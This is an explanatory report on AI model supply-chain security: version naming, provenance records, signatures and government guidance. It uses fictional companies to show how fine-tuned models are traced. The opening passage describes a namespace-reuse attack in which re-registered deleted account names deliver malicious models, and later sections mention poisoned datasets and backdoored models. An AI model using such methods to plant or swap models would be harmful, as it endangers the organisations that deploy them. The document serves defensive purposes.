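Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face. They found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that were exposed because they referred to names anyone could register. Kaggle also offered several vulnerable models, so a user could receive a malicious model without visiting Hugging Face. The two cloud tests are good evidence that the attack works, but Saraf and Balassiano do not describe any criminal using it.

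The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The scan could still miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion, because the account would exist again by the next scan. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

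They advise users to pin models to a commit, keep copies of important models in storage they control, and search their code for model names, including in comments and default settings. Pinning works here because the attacker's repository would not contain the requested commit, so the download would fail.

A signature check would also catch the substitution if the user expects a signing identity that the attacker cannot imitate, such as a company email address. The check might not help if the identity is an account on the hosting site, as in the Kaggle trial. If such a site let strangers register old names, someone who took over a name might be able to sign as its previous owner.

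### Version numbers

Many software projects use semantic versioning, which gives each release three numbers. After version 2.4.1, a bug fix becomes 2.4.2, a new feature becomes 2.5.0, and a change that may break programs that depend on the software becomes 3.0.0. Hugging Face has no official equivalent for models, and producers mostly put version information in the model's name, in any format they choose. The title of LM Studio's page, *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*, contains a release date, two model names, a size and a file format, but no version number for the quantized files.

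In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. For 40.87% of changes to weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change.

Ajibode and colleagues also sorted the changes in major and minor versions into nine categories. They found no statistically significant difference between the two and concluded that producers often choose version numbers arbitrarily. Their results are a little more mixed, because major versions averaged 31 types of change and minor versions only 10, so a higher first number may suggest a bigger update, but it doesn't indicate what kind.

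A better rule is hard to write because semantic versioning depends on a clear definition of a breaking change. A programmer can test whether each function in a software library still works as documented, but a language model has no such list of functions to test. Further training can change its answer to almost any question, and a change that helps one user may make another's carefully worded prompt work less well. In its compatibility policy, OpenAI counts changes in behaviour between model versions as non-breaking, even though they could break a customer's application, and warns customers that the same prompt may work differently.

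A higher version number does not always mean a stronger model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most intelligent model and GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper one that comes close to it. A model can also change while its number stays the same, as GPT-5.5 Instant did when OpenAI updated it on May 28, 2026.

### When the weights stay the same

Even a strict rule about weights would miss changes to the tokenizer, the chat template or the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation). The weights work properly only with the tokenizer used in training, and a new system prompt can change a model's tone or what it refuses to do.

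| What changes | Hash of the weights | Commit hash | Model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Changes | Changes | Changes only if the producer decides so |
| The tokenizer or chat template in the repository | Stays the same | Changes | Changes only if the producer decides so |
| The system prompt in a company's own application | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The main loss is that test results can no longer be matched to what was tested. Suppose the hospital checks how Alder's model responds to questions about drug doses, and Alder later edits the chat template. The results may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same. A useful test record therefore needs to include the commit hash or manifest, the full system prompt, and the settings used to generate answers.

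### Aliases and snapshots

Customers of a hosted model have no files to hash, so they depend on the names the provider assigns. A snapshot is a name for one fixed version. An alias is a name the provider can redirect to a newer version, much like "main" on Hugging Face.

Anthropic changed how it identifies model versions with the Claude 4.6 generation. Earlier models have a date in their identifiers, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Newer identifiers have no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that they are snapshots and that an updated model will receive a new identifier. Although `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` look alike, only the first can come to refer to a different snapshot. Customers can check what an alias refers to using the service described in Anthropic's *Get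 a Model*.

OpenAI includes dates in some model names but not others. Its *GPT-5.5* page lists `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` as the default snapshot for the alias `gpt-5.5`. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only `gpt-6-astra`, with no dated version. The page calls this name a snapshot, which suggests that it is fixed, but customers can't tell that from the name alone because it has the same form as an alias.

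| Identifier | What the provider's documentation says it refers to |
|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The latest dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed snapshot |
| `gpt-5.5` | `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` by default |
| `gpt-5.6` | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `gpt-6-astra` | Itself, as the only listed snapshot |
| `chat-latest` | The latest model in ChatGPT |

The model behind OpenAI's `chat-latest` name changes often. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026, and pointed it to a newer model on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI offers `chat-latest` for trying out the latest improvements and recommends other models for finished products.

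Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model snapshot's identifier, but it says the surrounding systems can change, including safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word of an answer. Updates to these systems occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them, according to its records. Both models kept their identifiers. The fix improved their results on visual tasks, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to repeat their evaluations. Anyone who published test results for "GPT-6 Sol" in those first three days had in effect tested a different system from the one available under that name after the fix.

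The customer learns of such changes only if the provider announces them or tests of the service detect them. Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI plans to shut down both `gpt-5.1` and its dated version, `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, on April 1, 2027. After that, customers can no longer repeat an old test on the same version through OpenAI's service, whereas anyone who saved a copy of DistilBERT can still run it.

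## What do provenance records add to a signature?

A signature ties a model's files to a signer but doesn't show how the files were produced. OpenSSF points out that model hubs don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. A provenance record supplies the files' history. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a general standard for such records, covers the people, inputs and process involved.

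Provenance records let people trace a problem from its source to the models it affects. If researchers discover that an attacker has poisoned a public dataset, a company needs to know which of its models used that dataset, and it can't find this out from signatures alone. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, proposes combining signatures with provenance records and inventories so that people can search for affected models before deployment. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept from the Sigstore project, gives the example of a security flaw in a training framework, where provenance records would show which models may need retraining.

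### One fine-tuned model

Birch, another fictional company, fine-tunes version 1.2 of Alder's model on its own collection of clinic letters and sells the result to the hospital. It records how it made the model in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting ordinary software from tampering during the build. Google argued in 2023 that the framework suits models because a training run, like a software build, turns inputs into an output.

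A SLSA record is an in-toto statement, the same format that OMS uses. Its subject is the finished model, and its predicate describes the build and the particular run.

| What Birch records | SLSA field | Entry (hashes invented and shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | subject | weights.safetensors, b730… |
| Procedure | buildType | Address of a page describing Birch's fine-tuning method |
| Settings | externalParameters | Three passes over the data, learning rate 0.00001 |
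| Base model | resolvedDependencies | Alder 1.2 weights, 9c41… |
| Dataset | resolvedDependencies | Clinic letters, September 2026, 71d0… |
| Training code | resolvedDependencies | Git commit 3e8b… |
| Builder | builder | Address identifying Birch's training platform |
| Time | metadata | Start and finish of the run |

The hashes connect this record to others. The hospital can follow them backwards from the file on its disk:

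1. It hashes the weights, gets b730…, and finds the signed record with that hash as its subject.
2. Among the inputs it finds 9c41…, which is also the hash of the weights in Alder's signed manifest. Birch therefore named the file that Alder released.
3. If Alder has published a provenance record for 9c41…, the hospital can continue to Alder's own inputs.

The second step does not require Alder to cooperate with Birch, because anyone can compute the hash of a public file. The trail ends at the first producer who published no record.

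The hospital can't see the clinic letters, which are private, but the record includes their hash. If a regulator later asks for the data, it can use the hash to check that Birch has handed over the file in the record and hasn't removed embarrassing letters.

Birch's record omits how Birch obtained Alder's model and whether it checked the signature. SLSA has a draft format for recording this step, which includes the registry, the version and the date on which an organization admitted an outside component. At higher levels, the format adds the component's hash and the result of the signature check, and it distinguishes cases where the publisher offers no signature from cases where nobody ran the check. The draft is for software packages, but the same fields would fit a model, and distinguishing missing signatures from missing checks would be useful on sites where many models are unsigned.

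At its lowest level, SLSA requires a build definition to include the build type and the external parameters, but not the list of inputs. So Birch could leave out both Alder's model and the letters and still have a valid record.

### Inventories, ingredients and chains

CycloneDX, a standard from the security foundation OWASP, is broader. Its "ML-BOM" is an AI bill of materials, the kind of inventory for which the G7 has proposed minimum elements. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, covers a model's architecture, licence, intended users, test results and energy use as well as its origins. In this format, Birch would list Alder's model as an "ancestor" in the inventory's "pedigree" section. If Alder has its own inventory, Birch's entry can link to it.

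The guide describes a case very similar to Birch's, in which a fictional company, ACME Health, fine-tunes a public medical model on private patient data. The entry for the data has a name, the label "private" and a web address, but no hash, so ACME could replace the data at that address without changing the inventory. Another example lists Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the ancestor but gives no revision, so a reader can't tell which version the producer used. CycloneDX can record hashes and revisions, but a producer can follow the official examples and still leave out the details needed to check a link.

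For security and compliance, OWASP CycloneDX prefers giving each dataset its own entry, which can record its origin and signed statements about it, over describing the dataset briefly inline. The guide's example of a separate entry pins two public datasets to exact commits. Inline descriptions are meant for data that is hard to treat as a separate component, such as private records or a filtered slice of a larger collection.

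SPDX, an older inventory standard from the Linux Foundation, gained an AI profile and a dataset profile with version 3.0 in 2024. The AI profile has fields for training settings, energy use and known limitations, and a relationship called "trainedOn" connects a model to its data. Much of the training information is free text, which programs can't easily compare.

An inventory needs a signature for the same reason a manifest does. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned and recommends signing each one. Birch could do this by placing its CycloneDX or SPDX inventory inside a signed in-toto statement. It can use both an inventory and a SLSA record, since the inventory describes the product and the SLSA record describes the run that made it.

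C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is best known for labels that show where photographs and videos came from. Its guidance applies the same labels to models and datasets. The label lists each input as an "ingredient" with an address and a hash. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Birch would have to add its code and settings separately. C2PA also suggests separate labels for the training, test and evaluation data, so that a reviewer can check that the producer did not pick favourable test cases.

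Many producers train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that works only with its base model, instead of retraining the whole model. In C2PA's scheme, an adapter has the same two ingredients as any fine-tuned model. A company that runs the adapter can describe the combination in two ways. It can list only the adapter, which is concise but requires readers to know that an adapter needs a base model. Or it can list the base model and the adapter as an ensemble, which is clearer, but C2PA has not yet settled how to represent ensembles.

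*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, an unbroken chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer a model gives. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Version 00 is dated March 31, 2026, and expired after six months, on October 2.

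Under Sharif's design, a producer hashes every training document, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use, and signs the root. The producer can later prove that one document was in the collection without revealing the rest. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the proof needs 24 hashes. The design has no similar way to prove that a document was absent, so a patient who wants to know that a model was not trained on their records would have to see the full list or trust the producer.

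Each statement in Sharif's draft links to the previous one by including that statement's hash, whereas the hash in Birch's SLSA record, 9c41…, is of a file. Once the producer has signed the weights, nobody can reword its earlier claim about the data without breaking the link. But correcting an honest mistake in the first statement also requires new signatures on every statement after it.

Birch's model would fit the draft badly because the statement about weights links only to training data and has no field for a base model, even though Sharif mentions fine-tuning as a stage in a model's life. Quantized models do have a field for their source.

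OMS signatures may eventually contain some of this information themselves. OpenSSF announced plans to work with the Coalition for Secure AI on adding details such as training data sources, the model version and the hardware used.

### Where the entries come from

A program can fill in much of Birch's record without manual entry. It can hash each file when loading it, copy the settings from the command that started the run, and hash the weights at the end. *SLSA for Models* generates records this way on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud, two services that run jobs automatically.

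Model registries, the catalogues in which companies keep their models, are another source of provenance records. Oracle's *Data Source* documentation lists a model's Git repository, branch and commit. These fields help a colleague find the code, but they don't prove that the code in the commit is what ran, because an engineer may have edited a script on the training machine without saving the change to Git.

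| Entry | Usual source | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output hash | Program at the end of the run | Someone swaps the file before the program hashes it |
| Base model and dataset hashes | Program that loads the files | The run also reads data that the program doesn't track |
| Code version | Git or a model registry | The machine ran edits that nobody committed |
| Settings and times | Training platform | The platform's operator changes the log |
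| Licence, consent, method of collection | A person filling in a form | The person is mistaken, uninformed or lying |
| Intended use and known limitations | A person filling in a form | The entry is a judgement, and others may disagree |

Even an honest producer may lack reliable licence information to put in a provenance record. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found licences missing from more than 70% of entries across popular dataset-hosting sites.

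A reader can't always tell a computed entry from a typed one. In Sharif's sample record, the Merkle root, which is computed from the training documents, appears near fields for whether all the data is licensed and how many documents were flagged in a screening for poisoned data. An outsider who has the documents can recompute the root, but the licence and screening entries are the issuer's own statements. The same signature covers all three, which makes them look equally reliable.

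People also make mistakes when they fill in structured records by hand, even when they know the format well. In OWASP's guide, a sample entry gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Someone seems to have confused the 95% confidence level with the result. The interval should contain the score, and for a test of about 14,000 questions it should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. The same guide gives two different datasets the name "UltraFeed-back dataset". Software that checks only the layout would accept both entries, and a signature would preserve the errors.

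### When the producer's word is all there is

If Birch also trained its model on messages it copied from a patients' forum and left them out of the record, the hospital would have to rely on Birch's honesty, because no check of signatures or hashes would reveal the omission. The same was true when Cursor omitted Kimi K2.5.

Under the SLSA specification, the accuracy and completeness of the listed inputs depend on the identity of the builder, meaning everything that users must trust to run the build and record it faithfully. If the builder is a cluster that Birch's own staff control, the record is Birch's account of itself. Birch could instead submit its code, data and settings to an outside training service, which would run the job, write the record and sign it with its own key, so that Birch's staff never had a chance to edit the entries. The hospital would still have to trust the service,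 but a cloud company that serves thousands of customers has less reason than Birch to lie about Birch's model.

SLSA grades build systems by how hard they are to subvert. At its first build level, a provenance record has to exist. At the second, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At the third, the platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key where the producer's scripts cannot reach it. SLSA's draft for outside components illustrates the risk to keys with worms in npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, whose install scripts steal credentials and signing keys from the machines that run them. Pickle files and the Python programs in some model repositories pose a similar danger to model training.

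An isolated builder can still record an incomplete list of inputs. Birch's script could download the forum messages halfway through the run, and a builder that records only the files Birch submitted would miss them. To prevent this, the builder would have to cut off network access or log everything the script downloads. Birch could also add the messages to the file of clinic letters before submitting it. The builder would then record the correct hash of the combined file with Birch's misleading name for it.

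A hospital that trusts neither company could ask for hardware attestation. C2PA lets producers attach evidence about the software and devices that created a model. This evidence makes it harder for operators to run a different program from the one they claim to run, but it can't show whether patients consented to the use of their letters.

### Training the model again

An auditor with access to Birch's inputs could check the record by running the same code on the same data and seeing whether the result has the hash b730…. This is realistic if Birch lets the auditor use the letters, because fine-tuning a small model takes little compute.

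Getting the same bytes is hard because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order of additions can vary with the chip and the software. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so tiny differences accumulate and the final hashes don't match.

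A commenter in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, says this makes byte-for-byte reproduction extremely difficult on NVIDIA GPUs, even with identical random numbers, but expects the retrained model to perform about as well as the original. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that Birch's record is accurate, but a mismatch proves little unless Birch fixed the hardware, software and order of operations in advance. If the auditor can compare only performance, they could easily miss a small undeclared dataset.

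| What Birch did | An independent, isolated builder | An exact rerun from the listed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Named the wrong base model | Records the real one | Gives a different hash |
| Downloaded extra data during the run | Catches it only by blocking or logging all downloads | Gives a different hash, if the auditor blocks the download |
| Swapped the weights after training | Has a record that doesn't match the new file | Gives a different hash |
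| Mixed forum messages into the letters file beforehand | Records the mixed file under Birch's name for it | Gives the same hash |
| Falsely stated that patients had consented | Cannot tell | Gives the same hash |

For the last two rows, someone has to read the letters or ask the patients.

Few outsiders could afford to repeat all of a large model's training, but they may be able to repeat parts of it. During a long run, producers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. C2PA recommends treating each checkpoint as a separate model whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, run the training to the next and compare the result with the saved copy. Besides the saved weights, the auditor needs the internal state of the training algorithm, the state of the random number generators and the exact position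 in the data.

If a training run is divided into 100 equal segments, repeating ten of them takes a tenth of the original computation. Ten segments chosen at random would include a bad one about 90% of the time if the producer had cheated in 20 segments, but only 10% of the time if it had cheated in one. Spot checks can deter large deceptions, but they offer much less protection against poisoned data that an attacker inserted during a short stretch of training.

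Some producers now release enough for outsiders to attempt this sort of examination. On December 2, 2026, OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, announced Prelude 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, with its checkpoints, code, configuration and training logs. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes the data for the main training phase, but the consortium was still preparing the data for the final phase. Until the consortium releases that data, outsiders cannot repeat all the steps that produced the finished weights.

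### Admitting what is missing

Most producers of large models won't publish their data, and an incomplete record can look complete. Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for recording where training data came from, tries to make the gaps visible. It became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation in August 2026.

Sourcelume began with records of each dataset's origin, licence and the parties that have held it. It later added a record for models, which lists the identifier of each training dataset, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from it, and its share of the total. The producer marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear, who work on the project, argue that an honest "we don't disclose" is worth publishing.

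If Birch left the forum messages out of an unlabelled list, it could argue that it never promised to name everything. Marking that list "complete" would be a false claim, which a former employee or a leaked file could disprove. CycloneDX offers a similar label for the files in a model's repository, though its guide applies the label to the contents of the model package, not to what went into training.

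Sourcelume puts claims in a common format at a stable address so that others can compare them. Anyone could notice, for instance, that the shares a producer reports don't add up to 100%, or that two producers give different licences for the same dataset. Sourcelume does not judge whether the claims are true. In the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), the project's chair, Jamie Goodyear, describes a signed record as "accountability" and not an endorsement.

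So far the project has tested its dataset records on DFM Mímir, a public training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project. The developers checked the entries one by one against the tables in the corpus's own report. This shows that the format can describe a real corpus, but not that the report was accurate. For the model record, the project has published a demonstration with a tiny sample model to show how the software creates a record. The developers of such a model can know everything that went into it, but a company that assembled its training data from hundreds of sources over several years may not be able to mark its list "complete".

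## What do voluntary standards and government guidance ask for?

Apache Sourcelume gives producers a standard way to admit that a record is incomplete, but they can still publish no record at all. Cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have begun to describe what producers should record and what buyers should ask for. None of their documents is a law, so whether a company has to follow one depends on its contracts and on the law. In most of the documents, "shall" marks something a company has to do before it can claim to follow the document, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option.

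### The G7's minimum elements

On May 12, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of 50 elements that an AI bill of materials should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Thirteen concern models and ten concern datasets. The rest cover the bill of materials itself, the wider AI system, and the system's infrastructure, security and performance. The 50 elements supplement the usual ones for software, because an AI system is also software.

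The group writes that the elements "are not mandatory" and that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. It mostly uses "should", with "may" for extras such as adding a commit hash to a model's identifiers. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's page on the list, says the list is expected to change as AI develops. A law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests that the list could still help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act.

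Suppose Birch, the fictional company that fine-tuned Alder's model on clinic letters, fills in the elements that identify a model.

| Element | What the G7 group asks for | What Birch could enter (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Whoever created the model, with several entries allowed | Alder (original training), Birch (fine-tuning) |
| Identifier | At least one, and all of them if there are several | A Package URL and a commit hash |
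| Version | The producer's own version label, or "unknown" | 1.0 |
| Timestamp | Date and time of the latest update | October 5, 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Hash value and algorithm | A hash of the model, and the function that produced it | b730…, SHA-256 |
| Description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage | "Summarizes clinic letters. Fine-tuned from Alder 1.2." |

This would give the hospital more information than many download pages do. But some entries are open to interpretation. For example, the timestamp may also be the model's official release date, so two careful authors could enter different dates for the same model.

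### What the G7 list leaves open

The list includes a signature, but only from the author of the inventory. The author may not be the producer; it could be a consultancy that the hospital hires to catalogue its AI products. The consultancy's signature proves that it wrote the inventory and that nobody has changed the inventory since. The list has no element for Birch's signature on the model or for the signing identity that a buyer should expect. If the consultancy received a tampered copy of the model, it would record the tampered file's hash and sign the inventory in good faith.

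The gap is smaller when Birch writes the inventory itself. Birch's signature then covers a document that contains the model's hash, much like a signed manifest. But the signature protects only the files Birch chose to hash. The G7 group's example for this element is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so Birch could hash the weights and leave out the chat template. The group also doesn't explain how to enter a single value for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights fill fifteen files.

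An author without access to the file should enter the hash as "unknown". This will be common for hosted models, which an inventory can then identify only by name, version and other labels.

Lineage is recorded mainly in the description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations. A person can read "Fine-tuned from Alder 1.2", but a program searching thousands of inventories for Alder's model may miss it, especially if others write "Alder v1.2" or "the Alder base model". The group also suggests listing known derivative models there, but the producer of a popular open model could never list every derivative.

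A second element can record lineage in a form that software can follow. It describes relationships between components, such as one being "largely derived" from another. If Birch's inventory has a separate entry for Alder's model, with the hash 9c41…, this relationship can connect the two entries. The group does not define "largely". Birch's case is clear, but someone writing an inventory for a model merged from five others in equal parts would have to decide whether it is largely derived from all of them or none.

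### The general list for software

In July 2026, agencies from 14 countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, updated the general list that the G7 list builds on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a list that another US agency published in 2021. It adds ten elements, including a hash for each component and a signature by the inventory's author. CISA uses "should" throughout and states that the elements "do not create new requirements". The elements apply to AI software, but CISA adds none specifically for AI and points readers to the G7 list.

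The G7 group allows several producers for one model, whereas CISA wants only one for each component, to help readers distinguish components that have the same name but come from different organizations. An author who follows the G7 list can name both Alder and Birch. One who follows CISA's has to pick a single company, presumably Birch, and record Alder's part somewhere else.

CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A LoRA adapter depends on its base model in this sense. Birch's fine-tuned model doesn't, because it is a complete set of weights that runs without Alder's model. An inventory could therefore meet CISA's definition without mentioning Alder. However, CISA advises authors to list code copied from another project as a dependency. By analogy, they could list inherited weights too, although CISA doesn't mention weights.

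CISA's list handles missing information better than the G7's. When an entry is blank, the author should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it, so that the hospital knows whether the author has an answer it can ask for. CISA also wants authors to have a process for answering questions about redacted security information, and says buyers may treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

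Another of CISA's rules suits ordinary software better than models. It lets an inventory leave out files that aren't code, although the inventory may include those that matter for security, such as configuration files. A chat template could be treated either way, but an inventory for a model ought to include it.

### Advice for buyers

Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 together with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US. NCSC-NZ's edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, says that organizations that develop or deploy AI "should" require and maintain an AI bill of materials and an ordinary software inventory, or equivalent documents. It also recommends that they write security requirements into their contracts. Although this is only a recommendation to buyers,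 a hospital that followed it could make an inventory a condition of buying Birch's model.

Under the NCSC-NZ guidance, organizations should check models with methods such as hashes and digital signatures, and keep a registry of the exact versions they have verified, tested and approved. Each new version has to pass the same checks before use. NCSC-NZ warns that these methods only compare a file with what its source published, so they can't reveal changes made before publication. It describes lineage tracking as still under development.

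Two of its other suggestions are hard to combine with signatures and hashes. One is to prune, compress or fine-tune a downloaded model, which can break up malware hidden in the weights. This also changes the weights, so they no longer match the producer's manifest. The hospital would have to verify the original first, then hash and sign its own version. The other suggestion is to build the model from its published components and compare the result with a checksum. This works for much ordinary software, but retraining a model rarely produces the same bytes, as Birch's auditor would find.

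### Frameworks and standards for AI developers

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to managing all kinds of AI risk. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the framework stresses the origins of data, relationships with outside suppliers and the documentation of model development. The framework mostly describes desired outcomes in the present tense instead of using "shall" or "should". A company could use it to decide that model records matter, but would need another document to decide what to put in them.

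NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gives developers more specific guidance. It extends NIST's general framework for secure software development and labels each item by strength. An "R" is something an organization "should" do, a "C" is something it should consider, and an "N" is only a note. NIST calls the document "not a checklist" and expects organizations to adapt or omit items according to their own risks, so two companies could both say they follow it while keeping quite different records.

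P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risks in software supply chains, links one of NIST's tasks to the integrity of software releases and another to delivering provenance and a software inventory. According to NIST, developers can track the code that defines a model's architecture with ordinary software tools, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and there are limits to tracking everything that happens in those stages. NIST advises organizations to do what they can and to document the parts that their secure practices don't cover.

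ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, uses "shall" to set requirements for how an organization manages AI. An outside auditor can certify a company that meets them. One of the standard's controls is a documented process for recording where data came from, though a company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. The certificate applies to the company's way of working. If Alder had one, the hospital would know that Alder has record-keeping procedures but would still need a hash or a signature to recognize Alder's model.

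The European standards organization ETSI also writes its requirements with "shall", and bans "must" from its documents except in quotations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has thirteen principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. They include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, and documenting data, models and prompts. According to AI News, the standard requires developers to provide hashes for model components. An organization that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice and record the risks.

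A hash requirement is more specific than the NIST documents' general advice on lineage, but a hash protects less than a signature because an attacker who takes over Alder's download page can replace both the model and its hashes.

ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026, to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline doesn't oblige any company to comply. Estonia's entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. For now, the standard's "shall" requirements apply to companies that promise to meet them, for instance in a contract with the hospital.

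### Levels of maturity

Among these documents, the Coalition for Secure AI's paper has the strongest wording but the least formal status. The coalition writes that a producer "must" sign every model artifact it produces, including those it makes by fine-tuning or quantizing someone else's model, and that consumers "must" verify them. The paper is marked as not being on track to become a standard. These requirements can be enforced only if they appear in a contract or in a company's own rules.

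The Coalition doesn't expect every organization to reach the same point at once, so it describes three levels of maturity:

1. At the first level, the producer treats the model as a sealed package and signs it. The hospital can check that Birch released these files.
2. At the second, signatures form a chain between a model and the things it depends on. Birch's signed record would refer to Alder's, and the hospital could check both.
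3. At the third, signed statements describe how the producer made the model, what properties it has and which rules it complies with, in a form that software can compare with a buyer's policy. The hospital's system could automatically reject a model trained on a dataset that the hospital distrusts.

These levels are useful for planning, but the Coalition provides no test for which one a company has reached. NVIDIA's signatures in its NGC catalog fit the first level. Another company could claim the second level just because its documentation mentions a base model.

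Companies at different levels also have to work together. If Birch is ready for the second level but Alder has never signed anything, Birch can record the hash of Alder's file but has no signature to refer to. The Coalition accepts that such chains will have gaps and recommends keeping whatever partial checks are possible. It doesn't say what the hospital should do with a partly verified model, so the hospital has to decide that in its own policy.

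For inventories, the Coalition suggests hashing each file in a model and combining the results into a single root hash for the whole release. Other documents can then refer to the model by that value. This would solve the G7 list's problem with models whose weights fill many files, as long as everyone computed the root in the same way.

The table compares all eight documents. "General" means that a document covers the subject only in broad terms.

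| Document | Legal force and main verb | Identifier | Version | Hash | Signature | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 elements (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group) | Voluntary, "should" | At least one | Yes, or "unknown" | Yes, or "unknown" | Inventory author's | In the description, or as a relationship |
| General software elements (CISA) | Voluntary, "should" | At least one | Yes, or "unknown" | Yes, or "unknown" | Inventory author's | Only components needed for operation |
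| AI supply-chain guidance (NCSC-NZ) | Voluntary, "should" | General | Registry of approved versions | One way to verify | One way to verify | General |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, describes outcomes | None | None | None | None | General |
| Secure development profile (NIST) | Voluntary, "should" | General | General | Part of release integrity | Part of release integrity | Provenance, with limits for weights |
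| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, "shall" for certification | None | General | None | None | A process for data |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Voluntary, "shall" for conformity | General | General | Required | None | General |
| Signing paper (Coalition for Secure AI) | Voluntary, "must" | Optional root hash | General | Every file | Producer's | From the second level |

Only the Coalition requires the producer to sign the model. The government lists focus on inventories, so much of their value depends on whether suppliers create good ones and customers use them.

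### The case for inventories

Friedman and Leiserson argue that organizations can't manage the risks of AI supply chains without inventories. They know the subject well but aren't neutral, since Friedman led the US government's work on software inventories for years.

Their most practical argument is that inventories make it faster to find affected products. Suppose the hospital uses thirty AI products, and a researcher finds a hidden backdoor in Alder 1.2. If the hospital has an inventory for each product, it can search for Alder's hash and find the affected products the same day. Otherwise, it has to write to every supplier and wait for answers, and some suppliers may not know what their products contain.

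Friedman and Leiserson also argue that producers get little financial reward for spending money on good sources, because buyers currently struggle to tell a carefully sourced model from a carelessly sourced one. In their view, careless producers would lose sales if buyers could compare inventories.

Inventories could also help suppliers answer specific questions. A US law for fiscal year 2023 requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Friedman and Leiserson expect similar questions about AI. A European company might ask whether a model's training data came from places with data protection laws, and a supplier with good records could answer without handing over the data.

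They criticize the G7 list, however. Their complaint that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum isn't very convincing, because CISA's list is also voluntary and still gives buyers a baseline to write into contracts. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. Elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that one supplier might write a sentence and another fifty pages, and software couldn't compare the two. They also object that the agencies drew up the list without broad participation from the people who would have to use it.

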